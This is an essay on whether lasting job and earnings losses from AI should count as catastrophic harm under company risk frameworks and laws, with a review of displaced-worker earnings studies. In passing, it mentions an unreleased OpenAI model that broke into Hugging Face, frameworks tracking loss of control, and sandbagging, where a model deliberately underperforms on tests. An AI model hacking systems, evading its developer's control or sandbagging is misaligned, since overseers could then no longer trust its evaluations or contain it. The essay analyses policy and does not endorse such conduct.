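# Whether Irreversible Labor Effects Should Count as Catastrophic Harm in AI Risk Assessment

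## The question and the terms it uses

AI risk assessment means judging how much harm an AI model could do, ideally before anyone outside the company can use it. The companies that build the most capable models have written rules for it, and so have some governments. The strictest rules apply to harm severe enough to count as catastrophic, which in practice has meant weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape human control, and has mostly excluded job loss. But some people who lose a job never get back to the income they would have had, and there could be a great many of them if AI takes over work on a large scale. People who study AI risk disagree about whether such slow, lasting harm should count as catastrophic.

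Senator Richard Blumenthal of Connecticut confused the two sorts of danger at a United States Senate hearing he chaired on 16 May 2023 (official transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He opened with a list of harms he thought AI was already doing, including disinformation and fraud by impersonation, then called the displacement of millions of workers "perhaps the biggest nightmare". Later he read Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, Altman's own statement that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then said, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs", and asked Altman what his biggest nightmare was.

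The sentence comes from *Machine intelligence, part 1*, a blog post that Altman published in 2015, before OpenAI existed. The post is about extinction and does not mention employment. Altman ranked machine intelligence above an engineered virus as a threat because a virus, though likelier, would probably leave some people alive, and he imagined a machine that wipes humanity out while pursuing some unrelated goal.

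At the hearing, Altman did not correct the misreading and answered about jobs. He expected a significant effect on jobs but thought it was very hard to predict what form it would take. He said GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, would entirely automate some jobs and create better ones, and that dealing with the effect would take "mostly action by government". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology at New York University who sat on the same panel, was less sure that new jobs would replace the old ones this time. Marcus also said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman had never said what was. When pressed, Altman said he feared that the industry would do significant harm to the world, and that this could happen in many ways.

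Blumenthal's remark drew mockery on Twitter. Jess Whittlestone recalled it two years later in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*. She thought the mockery was reasonable, but argued that job loss and the end of humanity may be closer together than they sound. Blumenthal had put the two on one scale, and nobody in the exchange explained what would make one a catastrophe and the other something less, which requires a definition of catastrophe.

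### What a risk framework does

The definitions appear in risk frameworks, which are documents or laws setting out which dangers an AI developer must assess and how the results affect a model's release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve companies had their own frameworks, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. California now requires large developers to publish one, and the European Union has a similar code of practice.

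Most of these documents work in roughly the same way. The developer names a danger and describes how a model could bring it about, for instance by guiding an amateur through making a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, usually a level of capability at which the danger becomes real, and tests the model against it. A model that reaches the threshold needs safeguards, such as tighter security around its files or filters on what users can get from it. If the safeguards fall short, the developer holds the model back. METR found commitments to stop a release in nine of the twelve frameworks and to stop development in eight.

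OpenAI went through these steps in 2026 with its Astra model. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused work on Astra after finding that it might have reached the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. Another unreleased OpenAI model had meanwhile broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and introduced monitoring that needs roughly 20 percent more computing power. On 1 September, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model did meet the threshold because, with the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

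So it matters whether a danger is on the list. Covering a danger can add weeks of work and a fifth more computing to a company's most important project, but the framework requires nothing for dangers it leaves out, however bad they are.

None of the twelve frameworks METR compared lists job loss or any other harm to workers. The common dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself, and a few companies add manipulation or loss of control. The closest listed risk is unlawful discrimination, which appears in the frameworks of NVIDIA and Cohere and which, like job loss, can build up over many small decisions. It is a weak precedent, since METR describes both documents as concerned with risks in particular fields of use more than with catastrophe alone. Frazier (2024), in *AI Will Displace American Workers*, noted that the US National Institute of Standards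 and Technology's list of twelve generative AI risks ranges from chemical and biological dangers to privacy and bias but omits risks to jobs, which he called "j-risk".

Catastrophic harm means harm severe enough to trigger a framework's strictest duties. The threshold differs a lot between frameworks, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as killing or gravely injuring thousands of people, or causing economic damage that runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to show how the company meets new legal requirements, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. Any assessment of whether job loss is "catastrophic" therefore has to specify which definition it uses.

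### One worker's loss

The harm is easiest to follow in one person, as in this invented case. A 45-year-old claims examiner has worked at an insurance company for twelve years and earns $60,000. The insurer buys software that reads claims, then eliminates her position. After looking for work for eight months, she takes a job in a clinic's billing office at $45,000.

A displaced worker is someone who loses a job because the employer cuts or closes it, not through their own conduct or choice. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026) defines displaced workers more specifically as people aged 20 and over who lost or left a job because the plant or company closed or moved, there was too little work, or the employer abolished the position or shift. By that definition, employers displaced 7.4 million Americans from 2023 to 2025, 3.3 million of whom had held their jobs for at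 least three years. The survey covers every cause of displacement, so its figures can't be used to isolate the effect of AI.

The definition also leaves out people who were never hired. If the insurer stops hiring junior examiners, the graduates who would have filled those posts lose something too. A count of displaced workers could stay flat while AI closed off an occupation to newcomers.

People who lost jobs they had held for three years or more usually find work again, as the examiner did. In January 2026, about 66 percent of those displaced in the previous three years had a job, 18 percent were unemployed and 16 percent had left the labor force. Among those aged 55 to 64, only 57 percent had a job.

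Her loss is the difference between what she earns now and what she would have earned had she stayed. The second figure is the counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the event whose effect is being measured. Her new salary is $15,000 a year less than her old one, but that gap doesn't measure her loss because her old pay would probably have risen. Suppose that, after inflation, her old pay would have grown by 1 percent a year, and that her new pay grows by 2 percent a year as she learns the work.

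| Year after the job loss | Earnings had she stayed | Actual earnings | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,600 | $15,000 | $45,600 |
| 2 | $61,200 | $45,000 | $16,200 |
| 5 | $63,100 | $47,800 | $15,300 |
| 10 | $66,300 | $52,700 | $13,600 |
| 17 | $71,100 | $60,600 | $10,500 |

In year 17, when she is 61, she first earns more than her old salary, but she still earns $10,500 a year less than she otherwise would have. Comparing her pay before and after would miss this gap. On these assumptions, she would catch up in year 34, at the age of 78. Economists use the term earnings scarring for earnings that stay below what a worker would have earned, long after the worker finds a new job. The figures in the table are made up, and the size and duration of the gap for real workers have to be measured.

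The official survey provides at most weak evidence of lasting earnings losses. Among workers who had lost long-held full-time jobs and were back in full-time work in January 2026, about 49 percent earned at least as much as before, down from about 62 percent two years earlier. Because the survey compares pay before and after a job loss within the previous three years, it cannot show whether a gap lasts. The comparison will usually understate the gap because it leaves out the raises workers missed, but it could overstate the gap if the old employer was in trouble and would have cut pay.

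Researchers can't observe a counterfactual, so they have to estimate it, typically from similar people who kept their jobs. Blaming a particular AI model for the examiner's loss requires a second counterfactual, which is what the insurer would have done without that model. If the insurer would have bought a rival's model instead, the examiner's loss would have been just as large, and the original model's contribution to it would be close to zero.

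Scarring affects individual workers, while hysteresis occurs when a temporary shock leaves employment or output in a whole economy or region lower after the shock has passed. Suppose a recession, rather than software, had closed the insurer's claims office. Demand for insurance returns two years later, but by then some examiners have retired early, lost their skills or stopped looking for work, and the region settles at a lower level of employment than before. Scarring can occur without hysteresis. If the firm had instead replaced the examiner with a younger worker, total employment would be unchanged, but she would be just as badly off.

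Hysteresis in the strict sense requires a temporary cause. Software that does claims work does not go away after two years, so if it keeps employment low, the cause is still operating and the case is not hysteresis in that sense. The disruption could still be temporary, lasting a few years in which jobs vanish faster than people can move to new ones. Frazier's example of lasting damage, the town of Galesburg, Illinois, is ambiguous in the same way. It lost a Maytag factory in the early 2000s, and its median household income fell by 27 percent between 1999 and 2013. The factory did not come back, so the shock never ended, and the period also includes a deep national recession.

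### Persistent, irremediable and irreversible harm

People use these three words loosely, and an argument about labor harm can turn on which one they mean.

Persistent harm lasts for years. The examiner's pay gap is persistent, but a better job or a yearly payment could still close it.

A harm is irremediable if it has no feasible remedy. Suppose a small city loses its main employer, younger workers leave, and the tax base shrinks until the schools and the hospital decline. Enough money over enough decades might rebuild the city, but if no government has a program that works, or the will to pay for one, the harm is irremediable. Because this depends on what is feasible, a harm that is irremediable under one government's policies may become remediable under another's.

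Irreversible harm is harm that no amount of money or effort can undo. If a worker dies early because they lost their job, no later policy can reverse that, however generous or competent the government is.

Reporting on the frameworks has already blurred the distinction between "irremediable" and "irreversible". The last of OpenAI's five criteria for deciding which dangers to track is that the harm be immediate or irremediable. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* replaced "irremediable" with "irreversible", which is a much harder test for labor harm to pass. A ruined local economy might qualify as irremediable but would seldom qualify as irreversible, since people could rebuild it at some price. A test of irreversibility leaves mainly deaths, along with whatever else money cannot restore, such as the years a person spent out of work. Even those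 years are a difficult case, because money cannot return them but might fairly compensate for them.

### Three questions in one

With the terms in place, the disagreement that Blumenthal stumbled into separates into three questions:

1. Do labor harms meet the definitions of catastrophic harm that risk frameworks already use?
2. Should those definitions change?
3. Should labor harms weigh in decisions about releasing a model, even if nobody calls them catastrophic?

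Deciding whether labor harms meet an existing definition of catastrophic harm mostly means comparing the estimated damage AI does to workers with a framework's threshold. The answer may well differ between frameworks, and labor harms may fail to qualify for reasons other than size, such as a requirement that the damage come from a single incident.

Whether the definitions should change depends on what the frameworks are for, and measurement alone cannot settle it. The question is current, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Most of the document, it said, dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted the systems the company was building. The events that prompted the rewrite involved hacking, though, not employment.

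Whether labor harms should weigh in release decisions is also a separate question, because a developer can respond to them without treating them as catastrophic. It can release a model in stages, give notice to the most exposed industries, or wait a few months. OpenAI's public policy agenda (2026) suggests that the company treats labor effects separately from model safety. It places "Workforce and economic transition" in a part on resilience, next to education and deepfakes, and covers the safety of its most advanced models under another heading. This is consistent with Altman's 2023 statement to senators that reducing the harm to workers was mostly government's job.

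Someone can take labor harm very seriously and agree with Frazier on that point. He wants the government to collect far better data on how AI affects work, and he wants an emergency fund for displaced workers, paid for in part by taxes on AI companies. He does not propose holding models back, and he doubts that an AI "kill-switch" would much help a profession losing its livelihood. Someone else might think the harm falls far short of catastrophe and still want a company to slow a release, because the examiner and her colleagues would have had another year to find work before everyone in their trade was looking at once.

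## What AI risk frameworks count as catastrophic

AI risk frameworks define catastrophic harm by a set of conditions, and most require a danger to meet all of them. The conditions cover the harm's size, cause, novelty and speed, whether it comes from a single event, and whether anyone could repair it. Labor harm meets some of these easily and fails others outright.

As a test case, suppose that over five years employers buy AI software for routine office work and cut 700,000 jobs like the claims examiner's. Over the twenty years before she turns 65, she earns about $290,000 less than she would have, with no discount for losses in later years. If everyone in the group loses as much, the total is about $200 billion. The number of workers is plausible, since it is about a fifth of the number of long-serving workers American employers displaced, for all reasons, from 2023 to 2025. The loss per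 worker is invented, and real losses may be smaller or larger.

Companies revise these documents often, so dates matter. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February and July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed the last, version 3.4, as current on 2 December. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised changes to the framework that concern how it monitors, aligns and secures models across training and deployment, but did not mention adding new kinds of harm.

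### Size

In the footnote defining "severe harm", OpenAI says it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks would get proportionate attention, and that its other safety work covers many harms below it. At $200 billion, the test case only just reaches "hundreds of billions of dollars". Whether it does so at all depends on what counts as "economic damage", which the framework doesn't define.

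When an insurer replaces its examiners, much of the pay they lose goes elsewhere, as profit for the insurer or as cheaper premiums. A cyberattack that destroys a power station has no such offsetting gain. The test case therefore qualifies if economic damage counts only losses, but not if gains across the economy are subtracted, because total output has probably gone up. Under that second definition, it would fail even with 7 million workers instead of 700,000.

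Subtracting the gains conflicts with how people think about theft. No safety team would call a model harmless if it drained $300 billion from bank accounts, even though that would only move money from some people to others. But the banks' customers had a legal right to their money, and most American workers have no legal right to keep their jobs. Lost wages therefore count as damage if damage means leaving people worse off, but not if it means violating a right, and OpenAI's wording fits both meanings.

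The footnote's definition also includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. Some research links job loss to earlier death, so a large enough wave of displacement could qualify regardless of its financial damage, if early deaths spread over decades count the same as deaths in an attack.

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, described catastrophe much as OpenAI does, with thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current version gives no such numbers. A footnote gives "catastrophic risk" its plain meaning, the most severe harms that advanced AI could cause, such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". The only other indication of scale is the policy's threshold for new biological and chemical weapons, which covers weapons whose consequences could match or exceed those of COVID-19.

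The test case falls far short of Anthropic's threshold, since it costs workers about $10 billion a year, roughly one ten-thousandth of the world economy. But a much larger collapse of employment that brought down banks or governments in several countries would fit the wording of Anthropic's footnote without any dispute over what counts as damage. This definition requires the largest harm of all the company definitions and specifies the least about how the harm must happen.

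California's law sets a far lower dollar threshold but is still harder to satisfy. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property. About 3,400 workers like the examiner would together lose $1 billion, but the law counts only property. Although that includes intangible property, it is hard to see how it could include wages that someone expected to earn in a job the employer was free to end.

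In the Frontier Governance Framework, its compliance document for that law, OpenAI refers more loosely to "property damages or losses" and omits serious injury. A generous reading of "losses" could include lost wages, but nothing suggests that OpenAI meant to cover more than the statute does.

New York's RAISE Act originally defined a "critical harm" as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property. The legislature then amended the law to follow California's definition, including its thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. Even the original phrase "rights in money" would have covered the examiner's loss only if she had a right to her future pay.

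### One incident or many small losses

SB 53 also requires the damage to arise from a single incident. In the test case, thousands of employers make separate decisions over five years, and no single layoff comes near the threshold. The model's release does not count as the single incident behind all the layoffs, because the law requires an incident in which the model itself does one of the things on a short list, and being on sale is not one of them.

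The Preparedness Framework has no such condition, and two of its categories already count harm that builds up over many events. The lower of its two cybersecurity thresholds, "High", applies to a model that removes the bottlenecks to running attacks at scale, and OpenAI describes the danger as more attacks of a kind that already happens. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons likewise refers to the likelihood and frequency of terror attacks with known agents. But while every cyberattack is harmful in itself, and usually a crime, many layoffs are neither. A total for labor harm would have to leave out harmless layoffs, such as those where the worker finds a better job within a month.

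In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) went further by adding a warning level for manipulation. The level covers models that could systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, and it is tied to expected harm "at severe scale". Such manipulation works through many conversations, most of them harmless individually, and has no obvious moment of impact. Google's example is evidence that a company can include a slow, scattered harm in a framework built for emergencies. Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still aims to address severe risks from high-impact capabilities, but it has no level for the loss of work.

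### Causes that count

SB 53 limits catastrophic risk to harm from three kinds of model behavior. The model must give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or act in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. When an insurer buys software and closes a department, the software works as intended, a manager supervises it, and the layoffs are legal. Because lawful layoffs involve none of the listed behaviors, the list excludes labor harm completely, whatever its size.

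Anthropic's policy has a list too, a table of four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems that could sabotage the organizations relying on them, and the last concerns automated research in fields where rapid progress could upset the balance of power between countries. The automated research threshold is partly about replacing workers. Anthropic would consider it met if its models could fully substitute for all its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which the policy defines as within a factor of five.

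Anthropic has written a threshold for replacing one group of workers, including the price. OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement is similar but less drastic. A model reaches the "High" level when its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Both companies are concerned that AI would then improve faster than anyone could oversee, rather than that the researchers would lose their jobs. A threshold for claims examiners could have the same form, though it would be harder to apply because Anthropic can observe what happens to its own staff but not what happens at every insurer.

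Anthropic's list is also a minimum. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, which must cover at least the dangers in the table and explain the criteria for choosing which catastrophic risks to assess. Anthropic could therefore add mass job loss to a report without changing the policy. In the policy's introduction, however, the company says it wants to limit the document to the catastrophic risks it prioritizes most, and it leaves other concerns to its usage rules and its research on AI's effects on society.

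The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered persuasion, meaning a model's power to change what people believe. This category was closer to labor harm than anything on the current list, but the 2025 version dropped it. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of the problems it raises need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". OpenAI could give the same reasons for leaving out effects on jobs.

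Yet a year later OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework included manipulation again, as one of four categories of systemic risk alongside cyber offense, weapons and loss of control. The danger had not changed much, but this framework has to satisfy European rules that name manipulation. OpenAI still thinks that monitoring after release will handle manipulation better than testing before release, and it describes its own approach as exploratory. The episode suggests that a company may assess labor harm it considers society's problem if a regulator lists that harm as a risk.

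### OpenAI's other criteria

The Preparedness Framework has an open list of causes. OpenAI adds a category when a danger meets five criteria: it must be plausible, measurable, severe, "net new", and "instantaneous or irremediable". Severity covers the size of the harm. The other four need separate treatment because labor harm fits each to a different degree.

*Plausible* means that someone can identify a causal path from the model to the severe harm. Such a path is easy to identify for job loss. A model does the examiner's work for less than she costs, the insurer buys it, and she loses her job. The criterion requires only a path, although much of the debate over AI and employment is about how often such losses will happen.

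*Measurable* means that tests of a model's capability closely track the potential for harm. OpenAI's own test of job skills, GDPval, published in 2025, scores models on real work products from 44 occupations. But a model that can do a job's tasks won't necessarily displace the worker. Employers may not trust the software, a regulator may require a human signature, or cheaper claims handling may bring in enough new business to keep the examiners busy. Weapons tests have a similar gap, because a model that could help build a weapon does harm only if somebody tries. But security experts can describe what an attacker would do next, while economists disagree about how employers would respond. It is unclear whether labor harm is measurable in OpenAI's sense, and better data on adoption could change the answer.

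An outcome is *net new* if nobody could bring it about with the tools of about 2021 and without the most advanced AI. Machines were replacing workers long before 2021, so ordinary displacement is not net new. But OpenAI specifies that the outcome may be new in scale or cost, which helps the test case. No software available in 2021 could have replaced 700,000 office workers who read, judge and write for a living, at least at a price employers would pay. Because the baseline is older technology, this test differs from marginal risk, which compares a model with what rival models can do today.

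The criterion most likely to exclude labor harm is that a danger must be *instantaneous or irremediable*. OpenAI explains that once the outcome happens, its severe harms are either "immediately felt" or inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Most of the harm in the test case builds up over years, so it is not instantaneous. A worker feels the loss of a job at once, but only about a sixth of the examiner's total loss falls in the first year. If employers cut 140,000 jobs a year, the group loses around $6 billion in the first year, far below the threshold, and takes more than two decades to lose the full $200 billion. A defender of including labor harm could reply that the outcome is the layoffs, which are sudden and fix the later losses on the day they happen. But the severe harm has to be immediate, not just the event that causes it.

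The argument therefore depends on whether the harm can feasibly be remedied. A yearly payment could close the examiner's pay gap, so her case does not qualify on a literal reading, unless a remedy that no government will fund does not count as feasible. The framework does not specify whether feasibility depends on OpenAI's powers or a government's, or whether a program that could exist counts as much as one that does. OpenAI's writing on persuasion suggests that the company considers harms that society could address to be society's responsibility.

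OpenAI has applied the irremediability criterion leniently before. When it made AI self-improvement a separate tracked category, it described the risk as "potentially irremediable" because faster progress could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. It had not shown that the harm would be irremediable, and could hardly have done so. An advocate for workers could fairly ask for the same leniency. The cases differ, however, because a loss of control over AI could remove the people who would repair the damage, whereas the government would still be there after a wave of layoffs.

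The framework also has a second list, Research Categories, which is easier to qualify for. It covers capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet the five criteria, and OpenAI commits to studying them and working out how to measure them. The list currently includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI moved there partly because much of the relevant knowledge is classified, and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. Labor harm could be added even if it is neither immediate nor irremediable.

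It would fit awkwardly even as a fully tracked category. OpenAI's safeguards address two main sources of risk, malicious users who misuse the model and misaligned models that act on their own. The insurer is an honest customer, and the model does what the insurer wants. Refusing harmful requests would not help the examiner, because reading an insurance claim is a harmless request, and neither would watching for suspicious accounts. The only remaining safeguards are restricting who may use the model for which work, or withholding the model.

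### Texts that leave room for labor harm

Three other texts use broader language, though only one is binding in practice. The most important is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which the EU published in July 2025 to show developers how to comply with its AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it. Its safety chapter sets duties for models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the European market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models.

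The Code requires developers to always assess risks from weapons, loss of control, cyber offense and harmful manipulation (Appendix 1.4). They must then look for other risks, starting from five broad types in Appendix 1.1 that include risks to public health and to society as a whole. The appendix's examples include risks to "economic security". If a developer concludes that one of these is a systemic risk, it must, as with cyberattacks, model how the harm could happen, estimate the risk, and decide whether it is acceptable before putting the model on the market.

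The Code does not define "economic security," and the phrase may not cover workers' incomes. Labor economists use it to mean a steady income, but in Brussels it usually refers to the security of states. The European Economic Security Strategy of 2023 covers fragile supply chains, attacks on infrastructure, technology leaking to rivals, and countries that use trade as a weapon. A recital of the AI Act refers to "public and economic security," which also sounds more like defense than wages. The case for labor harm does not depend on the phrase, because the type "society as a whole" is broad enough to include mass unemployment under either meaning.

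The harder condition to meet is that the risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. If an older, cheaper model can process insurance claims, a claims examiner's job loss has little to do with frontier models. Less advanced models tend to become able to do more work over time, so a task that needs the best model this year may need only a mediocre one in two years. The condition would be easier to meet for jobs that only the newest models can do, but the evidence about those jobs covers the shortest period.

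Appendix 1.2.2 of the Code adds characteristics that count toward a systemic risk, though not all are required. One is that the harm is difficult or impossible to reverse. This is much easier to satisfy than strict irreversibility, and an earnings gap that lasts twenty years would qualify. Another is high speed, which labor harm would fit poorly. Slowness only weakens the case under the Code, whereas under the Preparedness Framework a slow harm must also be beyond remedy.

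The wider wording has so far had no visible effect at OpenAI. The Frontier Governance Framework, the company's public summary of how it follows the Code, lists only the four categories that Appendix 1.4 makes compulsory. It describes a process for identifying systemic risks, and OpenAI presents the list as current, so it could grow. The document does not show whether anyone considered effects on jobs and rejected them, or never raised the subject.

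In the United States, the clearest wording is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, S. 2938, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The bill would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before release, and would fine those who refused at least $1 million a day. The program would gather evidence on the likelihood of an "adverse AI incident", which the bill defines to include loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition or "healthy labor markets".

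The bill, which has not become law, puts labor harm on the same list as loss of control, which no company framework does. It also uses the word "incident" broadly. Erosion is slow almost by definition, so the senators evidently accepted that an incident can take years. But the bill gives no figure for "significant" and doesn't describe a healthy labor market, so an official could find that the test case qualifies, or that 700,000 jobs in a workforce of about 170 million are too few.

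China's AI Safety Governance Framework is broader still but has the least force. Version 2.0, which a national cybersecurity standards committee published in September 2025, lists job disruption as a risk to society because AI can reduce demand for traditional labor. It also covers weapons misuse and loss of human control. The framework is guidance for developers, officials and users, and it sets no level of job losses that would stop a release or trigger any other specific response.

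The table gives the results for the test case of 700,000 office workers. "None" means the document has no such condition, so labor harm cannot fail it. The Preparedness Framework requires a danger to meet only one of the last two conditions, and the EU Code makes both optional.

| Document | Size | Single event | Cause | Novelty | Speed | Lack of remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Unclear | None | Meets | Unclear | Fails | Unclear |
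| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | None | None | None |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Fails | None | Unclear | None | None | None |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework | Unclear | None | Fails | None | None | None |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | Fails | Fails | Fails | None | None | None |
| EU Code of Practice | Unclear | None | Unclear | Unclear | Fails | Meets |
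| S. 2938 (not law) | Unclear | Unclear | Meets | None | None | None |
| China's AI Safety Governance Framework | None | None | Meets | None | None | None |

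## Measuring what displaced workers lose in earnings

The $200 billion total in the test case is based on an invented loss of $290,000 per office worker over twenty years. Labor economists have been measuring real losses since the early 1990s, mostly with event studies. These compare the earnings of workers who lost their jobs in a mass layoff with those of similar workers who kept theirs, from several years before the layoff to many years after. The earnings of the workers who kept their jobs are used to estimate what the displaced workers would have earned without the layoff.

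The method needs records that follow the same people for a decade or more, so researchers use data governments collect to run social security or unemployment insurance. These records show each worker's pay from each employer. Researchers can also count the people on each payroll to see when an employer shrank, so they don't depend on workers' own accounts of why they left.

### How an event study works

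Suppose that three years before a layoff, the workers who will lose their jobs earn $50,000 on average and the comparison workers earn $52,000. Five years after the layoff, the displaced workers earn $46,000 and the comparison workers earn $58,000. Displaced workers' earnings have fallen by $4,000 while comparison workers' earnings have risen by $6,000, so the estimated loss is $10,000 a year, or 20 percent of the displaced workers' earlier earnings. This estimate excludes the initial $2,000 gap between the two groups.

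An event study makes this comparison for every year at once. Bertheau, Acabbi and colleagues (2023), in *The Unequal Consequences of Job Loss across Countries*, ran the following equation separately for seven European countries:

yᵢₜ = αᵢ + λₜ + Σₖ γₖEᵏᵢₜ + Σₖ θₖ(Eᵏᵢₜ × Dᵢ) + βXᵢₜ + rᵢₜ

- yᵢₜ is what worker i earned in year t, with a zero for a year without work.
- αᵢ is a fixed amount for each worker. It absorbs anything constant about a person, such as schooling, that always made them earn more or less than others.
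- λₜ is an amount for each calendar year, which absorbs booms and recessions that affect everyone.
- Eᵏᵢₜ equals 1 if year t is k years after the layoff (or before it, when k is negative) and 0 otherwise. Each comparison worker takes the layoff date of the displaced worker they are paired with, so γₖ traces how earnings move around that date for people who kept their jobs.
- Dᵢ equals 1 for displaced workers and 0 for the others. θₖ is therefore the extra change in displaced workers' earnings in year k, which is the loss the researchers want to know.
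- Xᵢₜ adjusts for age, and rᵢₜ is whatever remains unexplained.

Here k runs from five years before the layoff to five years after. The equation requires a baseline year, so Bertheau and colleagues set θ to zero three years before the layoff and measure every other θ relative to that year. In the invented example, θ₅ is −$10,000.

The values of θ from before the layoff are a check on the method. If they stay close to zero, the two groups' earnings were moving in parallel. That makes it more believable that they would have continued to do so without the layoff, though this remains an assumption.

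### How much workers lose, and for how long

*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1992) set the pattern for this research. It used quarterly records from Pennsylvania for 1974 to 1986 to follow people who had been with the same employer since at least 1974. About 9,600 of them left between 1980 and 1986, and about 14,000 stayed. The study counted a departure as part of a mass layoff if the employer's workforce had shrunk by more than 30 percent from its late-1970s peak.

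Six years after such a departure, workers were still earning $1,500 a quarter less than expected, a loss equal to 25 percent of their old earnings. The gap had hardly narrowed since the third year. Their earnings were already slipping three years before they left, and were about $1,000 below the expected level by their last quarter in the job. If Jacobson and colleagues had been able to compare with only one year of earlier earnings, their estimate would have been nearly 50 percent smaller. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of displaced workers also lacks a longer record of earlier earnings.

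Workers who lost their jobs in Pennsylvania in the early 1980s faced a weak labor market, with double-digit unemployment in parts of the state. *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss* (Davis and von Wachter, 2011) covered layoffs across the United States from 1980 to 2005, using Social Security records for men aged 50 or younger who had spent at least three years at a firm with 50 or more employees. Men who lost their jobs while the economy was growing earned 25 percent less than expected in the first year and about 10 percent less ten to twenty years later. Men who lost their jobs in recessions earned 39 percent less in the first year and 15 to 20 percent less in the long run.

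Davis and von Wachter added up twenty years of lost earnings, giving later years less weight. The average displaced man lost the equivalent of 1.7 years of his former pay. The average loss was 1.4 years of pay if unemployment was below 6 percent when he lost his job, and 2.8 years if it was above 8 percent.

By the same arithmetic, the claims examiner loses about 3.5 years of pay. That is about twice the average loss and more than men lost even in the worst years, so the test case is pessimistic. If losses were average, it would take about 1.4 million workers, rather than 700,000, to lose the same total.

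A large wave of AI layoffs could increase each displaced worker's loss by raising unemployment. Davis and von Wachter estimate that a rise in the unemployment rate from 5 to 9 percent increases the loss from 1.6 to 2.5 years of pay. If that relationship held, doubling the number of layoffs would more than double the total loss. But the unemployment rate explains only about a quarter of the variation in losses between years, and a wave confined to office work might raise the national rate very little.

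Schmieder, von Wachter and Heining (2022) found in *The Costs of Job Displacement over the Business Cycle and Its Sources* that displaced workers in Germany had losses similar to those in the United States, despite Germany's stronger unemployment insurance and lower wage inequality. They matched each man who lost a steady job in a mass layoff with a man of similar age, pay, schooling and industry. In the year of the layoff, displaced men earned almost 10,000 euros less than their matches, a little under 30 percent of their former earnings. Ten years later the gap was still 15 percent. German unemployment benefits replaced only about a quarter of the lost earnings, since people stop receiving them when they find a new job, even if it pays less.

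Differences between countries can still be large. Bertheau and colleagues applied the same definitions in every country they studied, so their estimates can be compared directly, unlike those from separate national studies.

| Country | Earnings loss after 1 year | Earnings loss after 5 years | Fall in chance of having a job after 5 years (percentage points) | Share of wage loss due to moving to lower-paying employers |
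|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 20% | 11% | 4 | 51% |
| Denmark | 18% | 12% | 4 | 44% |
| France | 20% | 12% | 6 | 68% |
| Austria | 39% | 22% | 9 | 57% |
| Portugal | 35% | 24% | 17 | 100% |
| Italy | 40% | 28% | 18 | 49% |
| Spain | 46% | 33% | 16 | 35% |

Most of the difference between northern and southern Europe comes from people who never go back to work. In Italy, Spain and Portugal, permanent withdrawal accounts for about three-quarters or more of the fall in employment. An estimate from one country therefore can't simply be applied to another, which is a problem for a company that releases the same model in all these countries.

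### Who loses most

Earnings losses also vary within countries, which averages do not show. *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023, last revised March 2026) examines Swedish workers whose workplaces closed. On average, their earnings fell by 24 percent in the short run, and about a third of that loss remained after ten years.

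They then trained a machine-learning method on part of the data to group workers by how much they lose, and tested its predictions on other workers. Earnings fell by almost 50 percent for the tenth of workers with the largest predicted losses, about eight times the fall for the least affected tenth. Even among colleagues at the same closing workplace, the worst-hit tenth lost 40 percent of their earnings, compared with 12 percent for the least affected tenth.

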